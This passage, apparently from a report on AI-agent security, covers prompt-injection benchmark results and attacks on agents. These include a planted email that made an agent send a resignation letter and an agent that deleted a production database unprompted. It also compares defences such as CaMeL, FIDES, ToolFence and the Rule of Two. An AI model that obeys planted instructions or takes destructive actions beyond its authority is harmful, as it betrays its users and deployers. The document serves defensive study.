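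In the older attacker's test, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 that received a valid response. The attacker succeeded in 9.77% of the requests Opus 4.8 handled and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The stronger attacker also failed in all 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

Those 2,826 requests were the ones the classifier did not flag as hacking, so the attacks in them may have been weaker than the attacks in the rest. We can't conclude that Fable 5.1 is almost immune, because the test did not measure how it would have handled the flagged requests.

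A developer who pays for Fable 5.1 and gives it a coding job may have an older, more easily hijacked fallback model reading the untrusted files. The fallback seems to do no harm on the Gray Swan benchmark, where attacks succeeded at about the same low rate with and without it. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

The fallback probably also explains why the rate for Opus 5 against the older attacker rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September. The July test measured Opus 5 alone, whereas in September Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests.

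### Screens and browsers

Agents that operate a computer through its screen or browse the web read a lot of text from strangers. Anthropic tests computer-operating agents with Shade, in 14 scenarios with 200 attempts each. It tests browsing agents with attacks by professional red-teamers, who test systems by attacking them. The September browser test had 110 environments with ten attempts in each. The brackets again give the number of scenarios breached.

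| Model | Computer use, no probes | Computer use, with probes | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% (2) | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 0% (0) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.18% (1) | 0.18% (1) | 2.09% (7) | 0% (0) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.50% (6) | 1.93% (5) | 6.04% (18) | 0.09% (1) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% (4) | 1.46% (4) | 0.28% (2) | 0% (0) |

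Injections succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 (0.07%) and five of 2,800 against Opus 5 (0.18%), so the difference could be due to chance. The probes barely helped either model here, though they helped a lot in coding.

Extended thinking seems to help protect models in screen-based tasks. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.18% of the time with thinking and 3.57% without it. In the July card, thinking had appeared to make little difference, but Gray Swan later found that its "without thinking" runs for the newest models had used thinking because a default setting had changed. Deployers who turn thinking off to save money may lose more protection than the July figures suggested.

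Progress was fastest in the browser tests. In the July version, which had 129 environments, red-teamers hijacked Opus 4.8 in 31.5% of attempts and Opus 5 in 3.70%, both without safeguards. But more capable models were not always safer. Red-teamers hijacked Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time, in 29.7% of attempts, and the cheaper Sonnet 5 in 0.93%.

With auto mode, which combines the probes with a check on the agent's actions, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in either version of the browser test. This is the strongest evidence that layers of defence work, but it does not show that the risk is zero. If the 110 environments were a random sample of all the situations an agent could face, the result would still be consistent with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.7% of those situations.

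The red-teamers also developed the September attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then reused them on the newer models. The test therefore does not show what the same people could do if they spent a month studying Opus 5 with auto mode on. Anthropic used to run a bug bounty in which outsiders attacked its latest model directly, but it was still setting one up for Opus 5 when it published the July card.

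### Training against an automated attacker

Providers improve these numbers mainly through adversarial training, in which they attack their own model and train it on the attacks that work. In December 2025, OpenAI described how it does this for the agent in its Atlas browser.

The attacker is a language model. It writes a text to plant, and a simulator shows how the browser agent would reason and act in response. The attacker uses this to revise the text and try again. Reinforcement learning rewards the attacker when the agent follows the planted instructions, so its attacks improve. OpenAI then trains the agent to ignore the successful attacks and continue with the user's task, and the cycle repeats.

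In OpenAI's main example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's boss a resignation letter. After the new training, the agent noticed the injection and told the user.

The goal of the training can be written as:

minimise over θ: the average over tasks of [ maximum over a of L(θ, task, a) ]

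Here θ stands for the model's parameters, a for an attack, and L for the harm that results. For each task, the model should do as well as possible against the worst attack. Nobody can search every possible text for that attack, so the developers replace the maximum with the worst attack their automated attacker has found, and the model learns to resist attacks of about that strength.

A better attacker can therefore undo much of the apparent progress, as the stronger version of Shade did with Opus 5. OpenAI has an advantage because its attacker sees the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders usually cannot, and because it has far more computing power than most criminals. But a criminal needs only one weak point that OpenAI has not already found.

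As with training on the instruction hierarchy, developers also need to include harmless examples so that the agent does not learn to ignore every email.

### From test rates to real attacks

None of these percentages says how often agents are hijacked in ordinary use. Anthropic selects its browser environments so that the agent always encounters the attack. Outside a test, most web pages and emails contain no injection at all. The number of successful attacks depends on both:

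successful attacks = encounters with planted text × success rate per encounter

To illustrate with invented figures, if each injection has a 0.1% chance of success, a company whose agents encounter 100 a year has about a 10% chance of at least one hijacking that year. A provider whose customers' agents encounter ten million would expect 10,000 hijackings. An individual deployer can therefore reasonably consider the risk small, even though the provider can be certain that some of its customers' agents will be hijacked.

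The success rate can also rise because the mix of injections that agents encounter changes. If attackers see that injections seldom work, some may stop trying, and those who continue will tend to be more skilled. Similarly, filters stop most spam, but spammers keep changing what they send.

Public records do not establish how often injections succeed, because they contain few clear cases. The attempts described in court filings were crude and nothing like the attacks that Shade produces, so the models' success in resisting them is weak evidence of how they would perform against a skilled attacker.

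### Is the problem nearly solved?

After the July results, some people thought prompt injection might be solved. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called the zero successes in 129 browser scenarios a big deal. Boris Cherny of Anthropic wrote that with a well-trained model, probes and auto mode together, the injection success rate in Claude Code "drops to ~0" (quoted in ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*).

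OpenAI had been much less hopeful in December 2025. In the post that described its automated attacker, it wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'." OpenAI sells a browser agent, so it had no commercial reason to exaggerate the danger, although the prediction also lowers customers' expectations.

In August 2025, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that no agentic AI system was secure against these attacks. A year later, in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), he drew attention to the new results and called the chart interesting. The results are an improvement, but they fall well short of solving the problem.

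Part of the disagreement is about what would count as a solution. No test result for a language model can provide the kind of guarantee that parameterised queries gave against SQL injection. Cherny was describing a measured rate, which can be close to zero without any guarantee. Companies accept measured rates for many other risks, as banks do with card fraud when the losses are low enough to cover.

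Card fraud is a poor model for prompt injection because a successful injection can be copied. A stolen card number usually affects one customer, but an injection that works on a widely used model could affect many of its users before the provider responds. The average success rate of past attacks does little to predict this risk.

The September results also weaken the case that the problem is almost solved, at least for coding agents. The stronger attacker breached all 40 scenarios on Opus 5 with the probes running. This does not refute Cherny's claim, because Anthropic reported that test without auto mode's check on actions, which might have stopped many of the attacks. Running the stronger attacker against auto mode would test "~0" much better than the browser results do, because the attacker would have practised.

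Even a perfect score on these tests would not show that an agent can resist attacks that look like part of its job. Gray Swan's scenarios involve leaks, destruction and unintended payments, which a check on actions has some chance of recognising. An agent could resist every attack in Anthropic's tables and still pay one of the tampered refunds that Zhang and colleagues studied.

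## Which changes to the surrounding software limit the harm?

An agent that resists 99.9% of planted instructions will eventually follow one, and it may delete the wrong folder even when there are none. Deployers can limit the damage in both cases with controls that work the same way whatever the model decides. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that use agents, suggests judging a deployment by its "maximum completed effect", the most serious thing the agent can finish before another independent decision. This would be a misleading draft for an assistant that can only draft email, and it was the deletion of a production database for the PocketOS agent.

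### Accounts and credentials

Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the access its current task requires. An agent that works through an employee's account breaks this rule. OpenAI advises companies to give each agent its own identity. An administrator can then see in the logs which actions the agent took, and can cut off the agent without locking out the employee.

In OpenAI's scheme, an employee's request creates a task token, which ties the job to the person who asked, the agent doing the work and the permitted purpose. The harness exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each for one service and one kind of action. An email assistant asked to forward a flight number might get permission to search the mailbox for ten minutes and to send one message to the owner's partner. Planted text could still lead the model to try to message a stranger, but the mail service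 would reject the request.

If a service offers only broad credentials, the deployer can write a small gateway that holds the credential, accepts a few specific requests and rejects everything else.

Read-only access is a good default because it prevents the agent from changing or destroying anything. The deployer can add write access for tasks that need it, and can often still withhold permission for the final step. In OpenAI's example, a coding agent fixing a bug may read the code, run tests and open a draft pull request, but may not merge the change. If the agent follows an instruction in a repository file to turn off a security test, at worst it proposes a bad change that it cannot merge.

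When something goes wrong, stopping the agent and revoking its access are separate steps. A token the agent has already passed to another service may remain valid after the task ends, and revoking the token does not stop work already under way.

A credential manager can keep passwords and keys out of the model's input, but agents also find secrets in files, as NordLayer's case showed. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes software that searches tool calls and results for text that looks like a secret and replaces it with a placeholder. This should work better for access keys, which often have a recognisable format, than for ordinary passwords.

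Even narrow permissions can allow an action that nobody authorised. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a subscription is about to lapse. The supplier and the amount are both within the agent's limits, so it could pay. But renewing would commit the company to a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. The company would need a separate rule that sends new commitments to a person.

### Sandboxes, outgoing traffic and recovery

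A sandbox limits which files, programs and network addresses the agent's code can use, but a harness does not provide one automatically. If a sandbox had made the live project read-only in the September 2026 accident, the operating system would have blocked Claude Code's script from deleting the files, whatever path it used to reach them.

Limits on outgoing traffic restrict where data can go. The simplest version is a list of approved addresses, but data can still leave through an approved address. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, private data left through a pull request on GitHub, a site that most coding agents need to reach. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) notes that if the sandbox permits sending email, the agent can still put sensitive data in a plausible message. The limits also have to cover the program that displays the agent's answers. EchoLeak sent data out when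 an Office program loaded an image, so a sandbox around Copilot's tools alone would not have stopped it.

ClawGuard fits these limits to each task. Before the agent uses any tool, a model uses the user's request to write rules about commands, files and network addresses, and the user confirms them. Ordinary software then allows the tool calls that the rules permit, blocks those they forbid and asks the user about the rest. In Zhao and colleagues' tests of five models, ClawGuard raised the average share of malicious-skill attacks that the agents resisted from 56.67% to 86.67%. The attacks that still worked may have used files and commands that the task also needed.

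Some destructive mistakes will get past any set of limits, so a service should first hide deleted data and erase it only after a delay. Railway did this only for deletions through its website. Agents mostly work through APIs, so the delay has to apply there too, and the agent's credential must not allow it to shorten the delay.

Backups need the same separation. PocketOS recovered its data because Railway kept copies outside the deleted volume. A backup protects against an agent only if no credential that the agent holds, or might find in a stray file, can delete it. Neither backups nor staged deletion can undo a data leak.

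### CaMeL: tracking where each value came from

A sandbox cannot distinguish between a report the agent sends at its owner's request and one it sends because of instructions in a stranger's email. Information-flow control addresses this by recording where data came from and restricting what that data can influence.

Willison proposed part of the idea in 2023. One model plans the work and calls tools but never reads outside text, while a second model reads outside text but has no tools. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a weakness in this design and built CaMeL to fix it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the steps:

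1. The planning model receives the user's request and no outside text. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a detail from an email or web page, the interpreter passes that text to the reading model. This model has no tools and must answer in a fixed format, such as an email address. The interpreter stores the answer without showing it to the planning model.
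4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value derived from another inherits its labels.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or denies the call.

For the request "Send the report to the address in Bob's email", the planning model might write this program:

```
email   = find_latest_email(sender="Bob")
address = ask_reading_model("Which address does Bob give?",
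                            email, format=EmailAddress)
report  = get_file("report")
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=report)
```

The address comes from Bob's email, so the interpreter labels it as untrusted. A sensible policy would have the harness ask the owner before sending the report, unless the owner already trusts the address.

Now suppose Bob's email contains planted text. An instruction to forward the whole inbox achieves nothing, because the program has no such step and the reading model has no tools. But the text could make the reading model return the attacker's address instead of the one Bob gave. The format check would not catch this, since the attacker's address is also valid. Willison's original design would have sent the report to the attacker, but CaMeL's policy stops the call because of the label.

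The attacker still has some influence. The owner might approve a lookalike address without reading it closely. If the policy trusts every address in the company, planted text could send the report to the wrong colleague without the owner being asked to approve it. If the owner had asked for a summary of Bob's email, the text could have made that summary false.

### What CaMeL costs

AgentDojo, the most common benchmark for these defences, contains 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel software. CaMeL originally completed 67% of them, according to Tallam and Miller. Later tests found lower completion rates. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks (30%). *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) also recorded no successful attacks against CaMeL. With the model Qwen3-max, CaMeL completed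 43.1% of tasks, compared with 66.3% for an agent with no defence.

Both papers present rival systems, and their researchers had to adapt CaMeL to their own tests, so the results may understate what it can do. Some of the loss comes from CaMeL's policies. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that turning on its policy checks halved its completion rate on the banking tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk* (2026) reports that protecting each agent with CaMeL also substantially reduced the number of tasks completed when several agents worked together.

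CaMeL is also slow. In Li, Cao and Xiao's timing test, a task took 81.7 seconds on average with CaMeL and 6.3 without it. Somebody has to write and maintain a policy for each tool, and a large company may have hundreds of tools.

A plan can also fail late. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a security agent that analyses an alert at length and then tries to disconnect a computer, which requires an approval the plan never included. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before it runs and sends any violation back to the planning model to fix. This could also prevent some accidents, because a rule can require a particular check before every deletion.

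CaMeL's protection against leaks has gaps. Garby and colleagues describe a program that changes a variable only if an account balance is below a certain figure. If the balance is higher, the variable stays the same, so CaMeL does not label it as secret. But anyone who sees the unchanged variable learns something about the balance. An outsider cannot write CaMeL's programs directly, so this gap weakens the guarantee without providing a ready-made attack. Garby and colleagues built an agent on a system with a machine-checked proof that covers such cases. The agent resisted attacks in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs on the banking tasks.

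### FIDES and ToolFence

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, Microsoft's version of the idea. The agent works in its usual loop, without needing a complete plan at the start, but the harness hides untrusted tool results in named variables. The model can pass a variable to another tool without reading its contents.

Each piece of data has one label that shows whether it is trusted and another that lists who may read it. When the agent combines two documents, the result keeps the limits of both. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read the other, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of the two. A policy can then stop the agent from emailing that summary to Dev.

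Sometimes the agent has to know what a message contains before it can choose the next step. If the user asks it to create a calendar event for any meeting request in recent emails, a separate model without tools can read the emails and answer only yes or no to whether each one contains a request. Planted text can make that answer wrong and can distort the details of the event, but a yes-or-no answer cannot carry a new instruction to the agent.

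In AgentDojo, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o, and none succeeded with FIDES and its policy checks on. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Set-up, with GPT-4o | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, policy checks on | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
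| FIDES, policy checks on | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Some of this loss came from GPT-4o's difficulty with variables. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with o1, a stronger OpenAI model, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. Both models are now old, so this part of the loss is probably smaller today. A better model would not recover the rest, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies deliberately block.

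ToolFence also keeps the ordinary loop, but checks the details of each call just before the call runs. A separate model reads only the user's request and trusted tool definitions. It lists which tools the agent may use, where each sensitive argument must come from and how many times the agent may make each call. Ordinary software then enforces the list. If the user asks the agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill, ToolFence blocks a payment to an account named in another message, as well as a second payment to the right account. If the agent needs a step that is not on the list, another isolated model decides whether to add it.

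With Qwen3-max, ToolFence cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 21.2% to 0%. The completion rate fell by only two percentage points, but tasks took 1.63 times as long. In a separate test with Llama 3.3, attacks succeeded 5.1% of the time with a check on where arguments came from and 24.0% of the time without it.

ToolFence's 0% attack success rate on AgentDojo is limited evidence of its security, because the attacks were fixed templates that nobody adapted to ToolFence. On AgentLAB, a benchmark that spreads an attack over many steps, 29.4% of attacks succeeded against it. Some made a harmful step look necessary for the task, which led the isolated model to grant a broad permission. CaMeL also stopped every attack on AgentDojo, but 35.2% succeeded against it on AgentLAB, so its AgentDojo result does not extend to attacks that look like part of the task.

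### The Rule of Two on an email assistant

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a much simpler test. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should work unsupervised only if it has no more than two of these properties in a session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

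This is broader than Willison's combination for data theft because changing something counts even if no data leaves. So it also covers an agent that pays refunds based on buyers' evidence.

Meta applies the rule to an email assistant, which normally has all three as well. The developer can restrict any one of them:

| What the developer restricts | How the assistant works | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
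| Untrusted input | It reads mail only from trusted senders | It misses mail from strangers, and a trusted sender may forward planted text |
| Private data | It works in a test mailbox | It is of no use to the owner |
| Outside action | It sends only to trusted recipients, or after the owner has checked the draft | Its summaries can still mislead |

Only the assistant with restricted sending resembles what people want from the product. It could send a flight number to the owner's partner without asking the owner for approval if the partner were a trusted recipient. The protection would fail if any address on the list of trusted recipients forwarded mail to the public.

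Meta also lets an agent change its configuration partway through a session. For instance, the agent could research a topic on the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

The Rule of Two does little to prevent accidents. The PocketOS agent deleted the database, and nobody has suggested that it had read untrusted text. It could both reach and change a sensitive system, a combination the rule allows. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges.

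### When human approval works

CaMeL, ClawGuard and the Rule of Two leave some decisions to a person. This works if the person has information that the software lacks and has time to use it. The owner of the report knows whether Bob has changed his address. A clerk who approves refunds can compare the amount with the order record, but only if the approval screen shows both.

OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected system and the destination, not just the name of a familiar tool. The harness should take these details from the tool call itself, because a hijacked model might describe the call misleadingly. The screen should also show the whole message, unlike the confirmation box in the WhatsApp demonstration.

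People stop reading approval prompts when they see too many. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in 1,000 were harmful, so the 93% approval rate among Claude Code users does not by itself prove carelessness. The 13.6% detection rate among Anthropic's paid testers is stronger evidence of carelessness. Willison notes that experts make mistakes too, citing the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged.

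In the earlier illustration of three assistants, the one that could read a mailbox and shared files and send email had an expected harm of $2,751 per malicious email, of which $2,700 came from sending. If its owner had to approve every message and caught 13.6% of the bad ones, the expected harm would fall only to about $2,384. An owner who saw few prompts and caught 90% would reduce it to $321, still well above the $51 for an assistant with no sending tool.

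So the harness should rarely ask the user for approval. Tallam and Miller propose three levels of risk. The agent could list calendar events without asking, but it would need a quick confirmation to move a file to a shared folder if untrusted data had influenced the move, and stronger approval to send email or money. They have not tested this with CaMeL. ClawGuard reduces the number of approval prompts by having the user confirm the rules once at the start. A user who does not understand the rules may approve them without scrutiny too.

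Approval by a second person, which Amazon reportedly did not require for Kiro, can also catch mistakes that the requester would repeat. But it delays the work, especially when an agent runs overnight.

### Who has to install each measure

No single party can install all of these measures. A developer who uses only the provider's API has to add them or buy them elsewhere.

| Measure | Prompt injection | Excessive permissions | Unprompted damage | Main cost | Who installs it |
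|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identity, narrow credentials | Limits harm | Corrects them | Limits harm | Set-up work; tasks stop when they need more access | Deployer, with support from the connected service |
| Read-only default | Prevents changes | Reduces them | Prevents most of it | An extra step before any change | Deployer or user |
| Secrets kept out of the input | Protects the secrets | No effect | Prevents accidental exposure | Some login faults need a person | Deployer or harness supplier |
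| Outgoing traffic limits | Block many leaks | Reduce them | Block some accidental uploads | Someone must approve new sites | Deployer or employer |
| Sandbox | Limits harm | Reduces them | Limits harm | Some tools and files are out of reach | Deployer or harness supplier |
| Staged deletion, separate backups | Allow recovery | No effect | Allow recovery | Storage; slower permanent erasure | Storage service and deployer |
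| CaMeL, FIDES or ToolFence | Blocks many harmful calls | Limits their use | Little effect | Failed tasks, delay, policy writing | Deployer or harness supplier |
| Rule of Two | Limits the worst outcomes | Reduces some | Little effect | One ability restricted | Deployer |
| Human approval | Helps if the reviewer notices | Limits their use | Helps if the reviewer notices | Time and attention | Deployer builds it; a person must do it |

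Narrow credentials and staged deletion are the most useful measures in the table for accidents like the one at PocketOS. They are also among the easiest to implement, and neither requires research on prompt injection.

### Do strict limits remove what makes agents useful?

People use agents because agents can handle jobs that nobody has planned in detail. Strict defences remove some of this ability, as their designers admit. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes eleven researchers whose patterns constrain agents "to explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks".

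AgentDojo, the usual benchmark, may understate how much a defence reduces an agent's usefulness. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen et al., 2026) reports that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan based on what it finds, so a defence can score well by holding the agent to its first plan. AgentDojo also contains few helpful instructions from outsiders, so making the agent ignore all of them lowers the score only a little. On a real shopping site, an agent that ignores a request to log in cannot check out.

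AgentDyn has 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life. Each requires replanning and includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party. Li, Wen and colleagues tested ten defences and found almost all of them either insecure or too restrictive. CaMeL lost much of its usefulness because it depends on its initial plan. Two injection filters, ProtectAI and PIGuard, removed so many helpful instructions that agents completed almost no tasks.

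These results support the objection to fixed plans and crude filters, but newer designs let outside information influence what an agent does without letting it authorise actions. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* presents one such design, called SARA. The agent can read everything, but once it has read text that suggests an action, any later call with real effects needs support from the user's request and from earlier authorised steps. For example, the agent can use a file number found in a search to send the file to Alice, whom the user named, but it cannot add another recipient, however often that recipient's address appears. In the main tests on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, at most 0.63% of attacks succeeded, and the task completion rate remained competitive with other defences.

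*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) relies on many tools returning important details in separate fields. A mail service puts the sender's address in its own field, whereas planted text usually arrives in the body. SPILLWAY lets an agent reply to the sender's address but initially refuses an address that appears only in the body. A local model can then overturn the refusal, but only if it finds that the user's task implies this recipient and that the user requested this action and content. This would let some requests like the one about Bob's email go through without a prompt.

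On all seven groups of tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, the standard attack never made SPILLWAY's agent send anything to a target the user had not named. But SPILLWAY's filter includes a rule that recognises the markers of that attack, so other attacks might do better. The result also doesn't count cases where the agent sent false content to the right person.

In ToolFence's own tests, Li, Cao and Xiao found that it completed fewer tasks under attack when it could not add permissions during a job. The share fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, while attack success barely changed. Flexible permissions can also help security indirectly. OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push people towards tools with less oversight, where none of these protections apply.

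How tightly a deployer should restrict an agent depends on its job. An agent that searches public websites and has no access to private data can do little harm, and it needs room to change its plan. An agent that pays bills can do a lot of harm, but its work is repetitive enough to fit narrow rules. FIDES blocked many of AgentDojo's banking tasks because they relied on instructions in a file. ToolFence can allow such a payment by requiring the recipient to come from the bill the user named. If an attacker wrote that bill, the payment would still go through.
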